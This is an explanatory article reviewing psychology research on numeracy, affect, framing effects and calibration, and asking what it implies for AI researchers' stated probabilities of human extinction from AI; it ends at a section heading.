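# Numeracy, Feeling and Probability Judgment: Are AI Researchers' Extinction Percentages Calibrated or Emotionally Charged?

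## What do numeracy, affect and calibration mean?

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities. Psychologists who study judgment and decision making began to measure it with short tests in the late 1990s and found that it predicts much more than skill at arithmetic. People who score well tend to be less swayed by how a figure is worded. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) reported in *Numeracy and decision making* that numerate people also drew stronger or more precise feelings from numbers, which generally helped their decisions but sometimes made them worse.

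Many researchers in machine learning and in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have given an extinction estimate, a percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction or, in many surveys, similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. These researchers work with numbers for a living. Their skill may make their estimates more accurate than other people's, make "10%" feel weightier to them than it would to someone who is vague about percentages, or both.

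### Numeracy

Objective numeracy is numerical ability as measured by a test with right and wrong answers. One widely used test has eleven items. *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) lists them with the share of 108 students in an introductory marketing course who got each one right. Nearly all the students (99.1%) could pick the biggest risk out of 1%, 10% and 5%. On a harder item, 70.4% could convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car in a sweepstakes into a percentage (0.1%). On the hardest item, 56.5% could work out that if the chance of getting a viral infection is .0005, about five of 10,000 people will probably catch it.

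The arithmetic is easy, but people make mistakes when converting from one format to another. Even so, about half the students scored 10 or 11, and the "less numerate" group in that study had five to nine right answers. High and low numeracy often mean only above or below the middle of the sample. A machine learning researcher would presumably get all eleven items right, so this test could not be used to distinguish between such researchers.

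Newer tests reach further up. Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, in *The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)*, wrote 84 new items and fitted a curve to each:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is a person's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is how sharply the item separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. In one item of middling difficulty, participants are asked how often a five-sided die will show an odd number in 150 throws. The answer is 90, and 48% of 600 online participants got it. In a much harder item, a person has a 60% chance of catching a cold in one year, and the question is the chance over two years. If the years are independent, the person escapes both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the answer is 84%. This item's estimated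 difficulty is at about the 99th percentile of ability. The same calculation converts an annual risk into a risk by the end of the century. A risk of 0.1% a year, for example, comes to about 7% over 75 years.

Subjective numeracy is how good people say they are with numbers and how much they say they like using them. The usual scale has eight questions, four about confidence with numbers, such as fractions, and four about preference for numerical information. In the data of Silverstein and colleagues, its correlation with objective tests ranged from .34 to .44, so self-ratings account for at most about a fifth of the variation in test scores. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes a memory task in which people who rated their numeracy low more often failed to give a number at all, while those who rated it high were somewhat more likely to give a wrong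 one. Liking numbers may therefore make people readier to supply a percentage without making the percentage more accurate. However, in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, subjective numeracy predicted confidence but not overconfidence.

Numeracy also partly overlaps with general intelligence. Silverstein and colleagues found that it correlated at .26 to .39 with Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, and at .22 to .35 with vocabulary. Adjusting for both barely changed how well numeracy predicted most outcomes in the study. The exception was the only task in which participants came up with their own probabilities for various events, and the researchers checked whether these were consistent with one another. On that task, the correlation with the adaptive version of the new test dropped from .16 to .09. An extinction estimate is also a probability people come up with themselves,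 so the evidence that numeracy is a separate skill is weakest for that kind of judgment.

### Affect

In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define affect as a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. They argue that people use such feelings as a shortcut because consulting an overall impression is easier than weighing pros and cons.

Integral affect is feeling caused by the thing being judged, while incidental affect is feeling caused by something else. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, imagine someone eating ice cream in a park on a sunny day when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a seven-year-old girl facing starvation. Their feelings about the girl are integral, and their good mood from the sunshine is incidental. Both can change the size of the donation. Incidental affect can do so because people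 easily mistake a passing mood for a reaction to whatever is in front of them. This mistake is sometimes easy to undo. In one classic experiment, the influence of mood disappeared once people noticed that something irrelevant, such as a rainy day, had caused it.

For someone estimating the risk from AI, dread at the thought of everyone dying is integral, and gloom after a bad night's sleep is incidental. The gloom should not affect the forecast, but whether the dread should is harder to say. Traczyk, Lenda and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People?* that integral fear can be useful, as when fear of losing money leads a person to look into several savings accounts before choosing. Evidence that a researcher's percentage goes along with strong feeling would therefore not show that the percentage is wrong. But dread is mostly a response to how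 bad an outcome would be, and a probability should express only how likely it is. A researcher who gives a higher probability because the outcome would be so bad is making an error, even if the dread is appropriate.

Feelings also differ in how clear they are, which is called affective precision. Peters illustrates this with a simple bet in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*. People can tell roughly how good a 7-in-36 chance of winning is because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The $9 prize has no such limits, so people are unsure whether to find it attractive. A feeling's clarity is separate from its strength, so a person might feel strong but vague alarm at "a serious chance" of catastrophe and only mild unease at a 2% chance, yet be quite definite about the unease.

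### Framing

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different judgments. In attribute framing, the descriptions concern a single quantity. Participants in one experiment rated students' exam results, and read that a student called Emily got either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. On average, they rated the work higher when they saw the percentage correct.

Risky-choice framing adds a gamble. In the standard problem, which Peters and Levin also used, a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody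 dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both programmes save 200 people on average, but most people prefer the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

There is some dispute about how much of this is due to gains and losses. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the positive information, the negative information or both.

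### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 5% chance, about five should happen. If the events are independent, the number that happen will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2, so three or seven would be consistent with good calibration, but twenty would be strong evidence against it.

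Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, give the standard formula for a person who has answered many questions and attached a confidence to each answer:

C = (1/N) Σ nₜ(xₜ − cₜ)²

For each confidence level xₜ, the formula squares the difference between xₜ and cₜ, the share of answers at that level that were correct, and weights the result by nₜ, the number of answers at that level. N is the total number of answers. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

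The Brier score is simpler and applies to one forecast at a time. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 5%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025;
- if it does not, the score is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025.

Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (The original version of 1950 ran from 0 to 2.)

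If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the average Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term and can reduce the second to zero only by saying p, so over many questions people score best by stating what they believe. For rare events, though, the advantage is tiny. When the true chance is 5%, saying 5% gives an average of 0.0475, saying 1% gives 0.0491, and saying 0% gives 0.05. The scores for 1% and 5% barely differ, even though the difference between those risks would matter a lot to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

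Forecasts can also have a low Brier score without being well calibrated. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which presents a model for predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days, treats a Brier score of 0.0162 as a sign of calibration, but low scores are easy to get when most of the events never happen. The paper's plot of predicted against observed frequencies is better evidence of calibration.

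The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100. If humanity is still around in 2100, a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025, one of 0.1% will score 0.000001, and one of 50% will score 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the lowest forecast will do best. But it would also do best if the true risk had been 50% and humanity had been lucky, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a single outcome is compatible with any estimate strictly between 0% and 100%. Collecting more estimates of the same event doesn't help, because even if a thousand researchers each say 5%, there will be only one outcome to compare their estimates with.

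A person's record on other questions helps us judge the calibration of their extinction forecasts only if skill on those questions carries over to extinction, and even closely related questions about AI provide little evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

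Some weaker checks do not need an outcome. One is coherence, or whether a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. For example, someone who gives extinction from AI by 2100 a higher probability than extinction from any cause by 2100 must be wrong about at least one of them. Coherent probabilities can still all be badly wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes another check, from a forecasting tournament on existential risks in which participants also had to predict one another's forecasts. Doing this well shows an understanding of other people's views, but whether it goes with being right about extinction is an open question.

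### Numbers read and numbers stated

In most laboratory work on numeracy, the experimenter supplies a number, such as Emily's 74% or the 7-in-36 chance in the bet, and the participant reacts to it. Someone who gives an extinction estimate has to produce the number themselves. In 2014, Winman and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether more numerate people produce probabilities that match the facts more closely.

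A study of 213 residents of Uppsala, Sweden, suggests that more numerate people are better calibrated. Participants judged 100 statements about geography true or false, such as whether France is larger than Costa Rica, and said how confident they were in each answer. The more numerate half showed almost no overconfidence, while the less numerate half were clearly overconfident. Numeracy still predicted calibration after the researchers controlled for scores on Raven's matrices and the number of correct answers. This is encouraging for numerate forecasters, with some reservations. The numeracy measure averaged two objective tests with a subjective scale, so it mixes skill with self-belief. Numerate participants also often rated two statements joined by "and" as more probable than one of them alone, which can never be true. Finally, people have had a chance to learn the sizes of countries,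 but not the risk of extinction.

Reading a probability also differs from estimating one in the order of events. A reader sees the figure first and then reacts to it, whereas someone making an estimate may already have a feeling about the risk and draw on it, along with the evidence, to reach a figure. A numerate person who reacts sharply on reading "10%" might still give the same estimate as a calmer colleague. A study would have to observe people as they make estimates to show that feeling pushes those estimates up or down.

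In practice AI researchers do both. They read each other's percentages before they state their own, and the wording of a survey question can change their answers.

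## What did the first experiments find, and did they replicate?

In four studies published in 2006, Peters and colleagues asked participants to grade exams, judge a psychiatric patient, choose between bowls of jelly beans and rate a bet. Each task involved a number that people could either work with or leave alone, and left some room for feeling to influence the answer. Participants also took the 11-item numeracy test, and the researchers split them at the median score. People with up to eight right answers counted as less numerate and those with nine or more as highly numerate.

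### Exam scores and a discharged patient

In the exam study, 100 participants rated the work of five psychology students, including Emily from the earlier example of attribute framing, on a scale from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Half saw the percentage of answers each student got right, and half saw the percentage each got wrong. The wording affected the less numerate participants' ratings more. Peters suggests that numerate people convert one percentage into the other and so have both in mind, while less numerate people have only the one they were shown and respond to how good or bad it sounds.

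The patient study followed up an earlier experiment by Slovic and others on experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Some read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to a Mr. Jones were likely to commit an act of violence, and 41% refused to discharge him. Others read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% refused. In unpublished follow-up work, Slovic found that percentages made people picture a fairly harmless patient, while the equivalent frequencies made them imagine "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

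In a version by Peters and colleagues, 46 participants read that of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones, either "10" or "10%" were likely to commit an act of violence in the first several months after discharge. Highly numerate participants rated the risk about the same either way, while less numerate participants rated it lower when they read the percentage. Slides from Decision Research, the Oregon institute where Peters worked, show an average rating of 2.5 for the less numerate people who read the percentage and averages between 3.7 and 3.9 for the other three groups. The gap is wide, but the groups had fewer than 12 people on average, so a few unusual ratings could produce much of it.

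Peters also points out that neither perception of Mr. Jones is necessarily accurate. The numerate participants were more consistent, but they may still have been wrong about how dangerous he was.

### Jelly beans and a five-cent loss

The jelly bean study tested ratio bias, the preference for a larger number of winning items even when the chance of winning is lower. Another 46 people imagined they could win $5 by drawing a coloured bean from one of two bowls. Bowl A held 9 coloured beans and 91 white ones, and Bowl B held 1 coloured bean and 9 white ones. The bowls were labelled with the chances of winning, 9% and 10%, so nobody had to work them out. Still, 33% of the less numerate chose Bowl A, compared with 5% of the highly numerate. If the two groups were about the same size, about eight less numerate people and one highly numerate person chose it.

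The researchers also asked how good or bad Bowl A's 9% chance felt, and how clear that feeling was. The numerate participants' feeling was clearer, and it was negative. Peters argues that this feeling made them more likely to choose Bowl B, while the less numerate responded more to the sight of nine winning beans.

In the bet study, 171 participants rated the attractiveness of a single bet. One group had a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise won nothing. The other group had the same chance of winning $9 but otherwise lost 5¢. On average, the bet without the loss is worth

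7/36 × $9 = $1.75,

and the bet with the loss is worth

7/36 × $9 − 29/36 × $0.05 ≈ $1.71.

The bet with the loss is therefore slightly worse. But participants in an earlier experiment, which did not take numeracy into account, gave it an average rating of 14.9 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for the better bet. Peters and colleagues found this bets effect only among the highly numerate. The less numerate rated the two bets about the same, which is close to correct because the bets are worth nearly the same. The highly numerate also felt much more positive about the $9 when it came with the 5¢ loss, apparently because $9 looks large next to 5¢.

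So clear feelings about numbers improved people's decisions about the jelly beans, because they could find the better bowl by comparing 9% with 10%. The same kind of feelings made decisions about the bets worse, because comparing $9 with 5¢ doesn't help a person judge whether a bet is better with or without the loss.

The exam and patient studies didn't ask participants about their feelings, although feeling is part of the researchers' explanation. Only the jelly bean and bet studies measured feelings, and they relied on self-reports from the same session as the choice or rating. Someone who had just turned down Bowl A might well report a clear dislike of its 9% chance, even if that feeling hadn't led to the choice.

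Another possibility is that the numeracy test was partly measuring general intelligence. Peters and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and the results held. But the participants reported their own scores, so *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, overstated the check when it reported that the researchers had measured general intelligence. People misremember such scores or round them up, and adjusting for an inaccurate measure removes only part of the influence of intelligence. However, the SAT has a mathematics section, so the adjustment probably also removed some of the influence of numeracy itself.

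Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018) later studied the bet with better controls in *The loss‐bet paradox*. They gave 458 online participants tests of vocabulary and nonverbal reasoning, and a questionnaire on how much they enjoy thinking. The highly numerate participants again showed the larger bets effect. They concluded that a habit of comparing and calculating drives these ratings, even after controlling for non-numeric intelligence.

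### A replication with 860 people

Zhu and Feldman repeated all four studies with 860 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their paper is a registered report, which means reviewers accepted the plan before Zhu and Feldman collected any data. This makes it much harder for researchers to try several analyses and publish only the one that gives the result they want.

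Each participant did all four tasks and then took the numeracy tests, whereas the 2006 researchers ran each study separately. In their *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter*, Zhu and Feldman argue that using the same people throughout makes failures easier to interpret. If three effects appear and one does not, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless participants should have spoiled all four.

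That is roughly what happened. The table shows how strongly numeracy was related to each effect when Zhu and Feldman split their participants into a more and a less numerate half, as in 2006. The last column shows whether the relation appeared when they used each participant's full numeracy score instead. The ranges are 95% intervals for the jelly beans and 90% intervals for the rest.

| Task | People in 2006 | Estimate with 860 people, split in half | Found with the split? | Found with full scores? |
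|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores, correct or incorrect | 100 | partial η² = 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | Yes | Yes |
| Patient, frequency or percentage | 46 | partial η² = 0.00 (0.00 to 0.01) | No | Yes |
| Jelly beans | 46 | Cramer's V = 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24) | Yes | Yes |
| Bet with or without a loss | 171 | partial η² = 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | Yes | Yes |

The effects were in the same direction as the original findings. More numerate people showed weaker framing effects and less ratio bias, but a stronger bets effect. Chambers (2023) called this broadly a successful replication in the editor's published verdict, *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*. An online atlas of replications lists it as the only replication of Peters and colleagues and records the outcome as "mixed". The two assessments differ mostly in how much weight they give the patient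 study.

For that study, whether the result replicated depends on the analysis. Zhu and Feldman had told the reviewers that they would judge the replication first by the original method, and with that method they found no effect. They did find one in the analyses with full scores, which Chambers describes as exploratory, though Zhu and Feldman had planned them in advance as an extension. The idea that numerate people react alike to "10%" and "10 out of 100" therefore rests on 46 people in 2006 and on one of two analyses in the replication. This matters for extinction estimates because "10%" and "1 in 10" are the same estimate, but numerate readers may not treat them the same way.

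Zhu and Feldman also asked participants how confident they were in their answers, and numeracy apparently made little difference. More numerate people were slightly more confident about their choice of bowl (a correlation of .15) and their rating of the bet without a loss (.10). They were slightly less confident about their exam ratings when the scores were given as percentages correct (−.11). The other conditions showed no clear relation.

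### How small are the effects?

Partial eta squared (partial η²) is a share of variation:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for "sum of squares", a measure of how much the ratings vary. The effect here is the interaction, or how much the influence of the wording depends on numeracy. The error is the variation that nothing in the analysis explains. A value of 0.01 for the exam study means that the interaction accounts for 1% of the variation in ratings that the other factors don't explain. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium.

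The one per cent corresponds to a visible difference between averages. If the four groups in the exam study were of equal size, the gap in average ratings between the two wordings was about 0.4 standard deviations wider among the less numerate than among the numerate. For example, if the standard deviation was one point on the seven-point scale, the wording might move the average rating by 0.6 points in the less numerate half and by 0.2 points in the numerate half. For the bet, the same calculation gives a difference of just under 0.6 standard deviations.

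The interaction, though, is little help in predicting a single person's answer: taking it into account would reduce the typical error in predicting someone's exam rating by only about half of one per cent. Nobody could tell from one researcher's numeracy score whether the wording of a question had swayed them.

Cramer's V runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). With two groups and two bowls, it is the size of the correlation between being numerate and choosing the better bowl. The 2006 percentages, 33% and 5%, correspond to a V of about 0.36 if the groups were equal in size, so the replication's V of 0.17 is about half as large. If the overall share choosing the worse bowl had been the same as in 2006, a V of 0.17 would mean that about 26% of the less numerate and 12% of the numerate chose it. The less numerate would still have chosen it about twice as often as the numerate, but the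 numerate would have chosen it more than twice as often as they did in the original study.

Ratio bias also has support from a different version of the task. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, asked 172 undergraduates to choose between a tray of 100 marbles and a tray of 10, over 18 rounds. In half the rounds, 10%, 20% or 30% of the marbles in the small tray were winners, and the share in the large tray was one to three percentage points lower. In the other half, the large tray had the better odds, so a student drawn to large counts would happen to choose correctly. The students also made one real draw for a candy bar. The more numerate students were again less prone to the bias, and those who took longer to decide tended to choose better.

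### Why did another replication disagree?

In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making* (2025), Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues tried to replicate eleven effects with 209 Polish speakers on Prolific, another website for online studies. They counted an effect as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the original direction. Six effects replicated with the numeracy tests from the original studies. For example, more numerate people knew more about finance, understood medical risks better and more often chose the option with the higher expected value. Two more effects replicated only with a measure of subjective numeracy. These were financial well-being and resistance to sunk costs, meaning willingness to give up on something despite the money already spent on it.

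The other three effects did not replicate. Two were from 2006, and in the replication numeracy made no significant difference to the size of the framing effect or to how people rated the two bets. The third was an effect of numeracy on how people draw conclusions from diagnostic tests.

In an exploratory analysis, Sobków and colleagues found that people with higher numeracy did rate the bet with the loss as more attractive. This finding and the main result can both be true. Suppose numerate people prefer the bet with the loss by 3 points and less numerate people prefer it by 1 point, each with a standard error of 1.2. Only the 3-point preference is significant, but the difference between the groups is 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is well within the range of chance. The claim from 2006 is about the difference between the groups, so the exploratory finding is compatible with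 that claim but is not much evidence for it.

The disagreement is most likely due to the sample size. The six effects that passed are simple correlations, and 209 people are enough to detect a correlation of .2 about five times in six. The three that failed are all interactions, which are usually harder to detect because they are differences between differences. In a design like Zhu and Feldman's, with effects as small as theirs, a study would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction for exam scores and about 390 for the bet. With 209 people, the chances are about 31% and 54%, so missing both would not be surprising.

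The result does count against effects as large as those reported in 2006. In 2018, Peters and colleagues calculated from the original data that about 137 people would be enough to detect the interaction for the bet. If that were right, 209 people should have been plenty. The two replications are therefore fairly consistent with each other if numeracy does change how people respond to framing and to the bet, but by much less than the first experiments suggested.

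The original studies were too small to detect effects of that size reliably. If Zhu and Feldman's estimates are right, the exam study had about a 17% chance of reaching significance, the jelly bean study 21% and the bet study 46%, so the chance of all three doing so was below 2%. Perhaps the effects were larger among those students than among people doing paid tasks online. But small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because with so few people only a large difference will be significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. These data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

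Splitting people at the median makes matters worse. The 2006 split treats someone with nine right answers the same as someone with eleven, but differently from someone with eight. If scores follow a normal distribution, the split multiplies any correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.8, which discards more than a third of the variation that numeracy could have explained. This would explain why the patient study found a weak relation with full scores but none with the split. The original researchers split the scores because they bunched towards the top, and many standard analyses assume that they do not. In the *Reply to decision letter reviews*, which sets out the changes to the replication plan, Zhu and Feldman nevertheless argue for using full scores because splitting reduces statistical power. A reviewer pointed out that the relation might not be a straight line, so they added a second kind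 of correlation that requires only that the relation run in a consistent direction.

Results also depend on which numeracy test researchers choose. Corser and colleagues gave their students both the 11-item test and the harder Berlin Numeracy Test. Scores on the 11-item test bunched towards the top, while 52% of the students got the lowest score on the Berlin test. The two sets of scores correlated at only .45, so many students would count as numerate on one test but not the other. Two of the effects Sobków and colleagues studied replicated with one kind of measure but not another. Trying several measures gives an effect more chances to replicate, so those two successes deserve less weight than the other six.

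Another problem, Silverstein and colleagues note, is that the established tests often contain items that participants already know, which is a particular concern with people who take part in many online studies. Zhu and Feldman could not watch their participants, so they asked for a pledge not to look up answers, timed the questions, and asked at the end whether anyone had used outside help. If some people still looked up answers, a few of those classed as highly numerate were not, and the true effects may be somewhat larger than the replication found.

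The sample closest to a highly numerate population comes from Japan. Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues (2012), in *Health numeracy in Japan*, recruited 300 adults to match the country's mix of age, gender and education, and asked them to rate the risk of an operation from its survival rate and from its death rate. More than half answered all nine scored numeracy items correctly, so a single mistake put someone in the low group. The high group's ratings barely differed between the two wordings, but the low group rated the operation as riskier when they read the survival rate. The study therefore supports the idea that wording sways less numerate people more, but not the usual explanation that a positive description makes things look better. Because the test could not distinguish among people with perfect scores, the study cannot show whether the most numerate of them were less swayed by wording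 than the rest.

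## When does numeracy fail to protect against framing?

People can easily undo attribute framing with arithmetic, because a student who got 74% correct must have got 26% wrong. The same subtraction works in the disease problem, where 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. But participants then have to choose between two programmes, and they can't use arithmetic to decide, because the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure programme.

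Either programme is a reasonable choice, depending on how much a person dislikes risk. Choosing the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other is harder to justify, because both versions describe the same programmes. A numerate person could notice this by comparing the versions, but participants in these experiments usually see only one.

### Do numerate people choose differently?

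Peters and Levin gave 108 students the disease problem and four others like it, about an investment in a bankrupt company, a wildfire, a drought and a cut in medical benefits. Each student read either all five problems framed as gains or all five framed as losses. The students marked their preferences on a scale from 1 (much prefer the sure option) to 7 (much prefer the gamble), and later rated each option separately from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

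The wording made no significant difference in the drought and benefits problems, where the gamble was better on average. In the drought problem, the sure option saved 5,600 acres of crops and the gamble saved an average of 8,000. Peters and Levin left these two problems out of their main analysis. In the other three, the less numerate students' average preference was 2.9 when they read about gains and 4.2 when they read about losses, compared with 3.1 and 4.1 for the more numerate students. The more numerate students shifted slightly less, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .07).

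The separate ratings suggest that the two groups reached their choices in different ways. Among less numerate students, ratings of the options barely predicted which one they preferred. Two of these students who gave identical ratings but read different versions would differ by about 1.3 points in their preference, which is the whole framing effect. Numerate students tended to prefer the option they rated higher, and the wording shifted their preferences by only about 0.6 points beyond what their ratings would predict.

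Peters and Levin conclude that the ratings almost completely account for the numerate students' choices. That fits the disease problem, where the wording added only about 0.2 points, better than the investment problem, where it added about 1.1. The frame also still affected numerate students when they followed their own ratings, because the ratings changed with it. Across all five problems, they rated the gamble 0.17 on average when they read about losses and −0.44 when they read about gains.

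The students also made their choices before they rated the options. As Peters and Levin point out, numerate students may have been better at keeping their ratings consistent with their choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence that numerate people are consistent than that they base their choices on separate evaluations of the options.

### A larger framing effect in a political survey

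In a much bigger study, numerate people were more susceptible to framing than others. Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, surveyed 2,813 American adults in May 2023, just after the White House and Republicans in Congress agreed to raise the legal limit on government borrowing. Participants imagined that raising the limit would affect 6 million jobs, and chose between two deals. Half read that Deal A would preserve 2 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-third chance of preserving all of them and a two-thirds chance of preserving none. The other half read that Deal A would lose 4 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-third chance of losing none and a two-thirds chance of losing all 6 million.

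As usual, most people (67%) took the sure deal when they read about jobs preserved, and most (59%) took the gamble when they read about jobs lost. Fitz and colleagues then estimated the probability of these choices for more and less numerate people, adjusting for education, income, political knowledge and other traits. More numerate people had a 0.72 probability of taking the sure deal in the jobs-preserved version and a 0.63 probability of taking the gamble in the jobs-lost version. For less numerate people, the probabilities were 0.63 and 0.56.

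The framing gap is the difference between the two versions in the probability of choosing the same deal. Anyone who does not choose the gamble chooses the sure deal, so the gaps are

numerate: 0.72 − (1 − 0.63) = 0.35

less numerate: 0.63 − (1 − 0.56) = 0.19.

The wording moved numerate people's choices by 35 percentage points and less numerate people's by 19. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fitz and colleagues found that numeracy raised the log-odds of the popular choice by 0.44 (standard error 0.14) in one version and by 0.28 (standard error 0.12) in the other. These add up to 0.72 with a standard error of about 0.18, which is almost four standard errors from zero.

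It is less clear that numeracy made people more biased. Suppose 46% of the less numerate found the question confusing and picked a deal at random, and the rest answered exactly as the numerate did. The less numerate as a group would choose the sure deal with probability 0.62 in one version and 0.43 in the other, close to the 0.63 and 0.44 that Fitz and colleagues estimated. The survey excluded 650 people who failed an attention check, but a person can pay attention and still not follow a question about one-third and two-thirds chances. If this is what happened, the wording swayed only people who understood the gamble, and it had a larger effect on the numerate because more of them understood it.

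This survey also defined "numerate" differently. The median score was 7 out of 11, so people with 8 or 9 right answers counted as numerate, whereas Peters and Levin put them in the less numerate group. The survey mostly compares people who struggle with percentages to people who are fairly comfortable with them, and provides little evidence about differences among the highly skilled.

### Does it help to enjoy thinking?

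Being able to work with numbers is different from wanting to. *Need for cognition* is psychologists' term for how much a person engages in and enjoys effortful thinking. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes a common view that people who think more deliberately are less susceptible to framing.

In the survey by Fitz and colleagues, need for cognition affected choices only when people read about jobs lost. As it rose from its lowest to its highest level, the probability of choosing the gamble fell from 0.76 to 0.37 among the less numerate and rose from 0.51 to 0.74 among the numerate. Fitz and colleagues take this to mean that effortful thinking reduces the framing effect in less numerate people and increases it in numerate people. A numerate person who thinks hard about a loss might, for instance, dwell on the one-third chance of avoiding it altogether.

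Among people who least enjoyed thinking (those low in "need for cognition"), the less numerate chose the gamble more often than the numerate did, so the main finding does not hold for everyone. Political knowledge interacted with need for cognition in much the same way, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to skill with numbers. In Peters and Levin's experiment, however, need for cognition did not predict choices. The safest conclusion is that enjoying thinking does not reliably protect against framing.

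### Accountants and students

Professionals who work with numbers every day are a better comparison for AI researchers than the general public. For *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) recruited 648 college students and 259 certified public accountants who had practiced for an average of 11 years. The researchers did not test the accountants' numeracy, but accountants have to pass exams full of calculation, and those in earlier research scored highly on numeracy tests.

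Each participant answered the disease problem in one frame and a business problem in the other. In the business problem, a company faces a $300,000 fine for outdated pollution controls. It can save $100,000 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all $300,000. The loss version describes the sure option as a $200,000 fine. The table shows the results, averaged over both problems, beside the probabilities from the jobs survey.

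| Participants | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate adults (Fitz and colleagues) | 37% | 56% | 19 |
| Numerate adults (Fitz and colleagues) | 28% | 63% | 35 |
| Students (Reyna and colleagues) | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| Accountants (Reyna and colleagues) | 42% | 78% | 36 |

The accountants took more risks than the students in both frames, but the wording changed both groups' choices by almost the same amount. The accountants were no better protected than the students in the business problem, where their training should have helped most. The framing effect there was slightly smaller than in the disease problem for both groups. The accountants were more confident in their choices than the students, so confidence did not show that someone had avoided the bias.

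Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone the cognitive reflection test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The framing gap was 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and 44 points among those who solved all three. Accountants showed no steady trend, but even those with perfect scores had a gap of 25 points.

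About a third of each group got all three puzzles right, compared with 17% in earlier studies. The puzzles require some arithmetic, so the students were probably quite numerate too, which makes the similarity between the groups weak evidence about the effect of numeracy. The size of the accountants' framing effect is better evidence, because it should have been close to zero if skill with numbers were enough to prevent framing.

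### The Allais paradox

The same participants faced two problems that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one, they chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, they chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with either gamble paying nothing otherwise.

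Many people take the certain million in one problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. Each choice seems sensible, but together they conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, each outcome has a value to the person, or utility, and the person chooses the option with the highest average utility. If u(1) is the utility of $1 million, u(5) is the utility of $5 million, and nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain million implies

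u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the other problem implies

0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

Both cannot be true, however much or little the person likes money or risk.

Among the students, 54% chose the riskier option when the alternative was a certain million, and 90% did so when both options were gambles. The accountants' figures were 55% and 85%. More than half of each group made consistent choices, but among the accountants who switched, 92 followed the paradox by choosing the certain million in one problem and the riskier gamble in the other, while only 18 switched the opposite way. The riskier option was worth $390,000 more on average in both problems, so accountants who went by expected value alone would have chosen it both times.

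### Some against none

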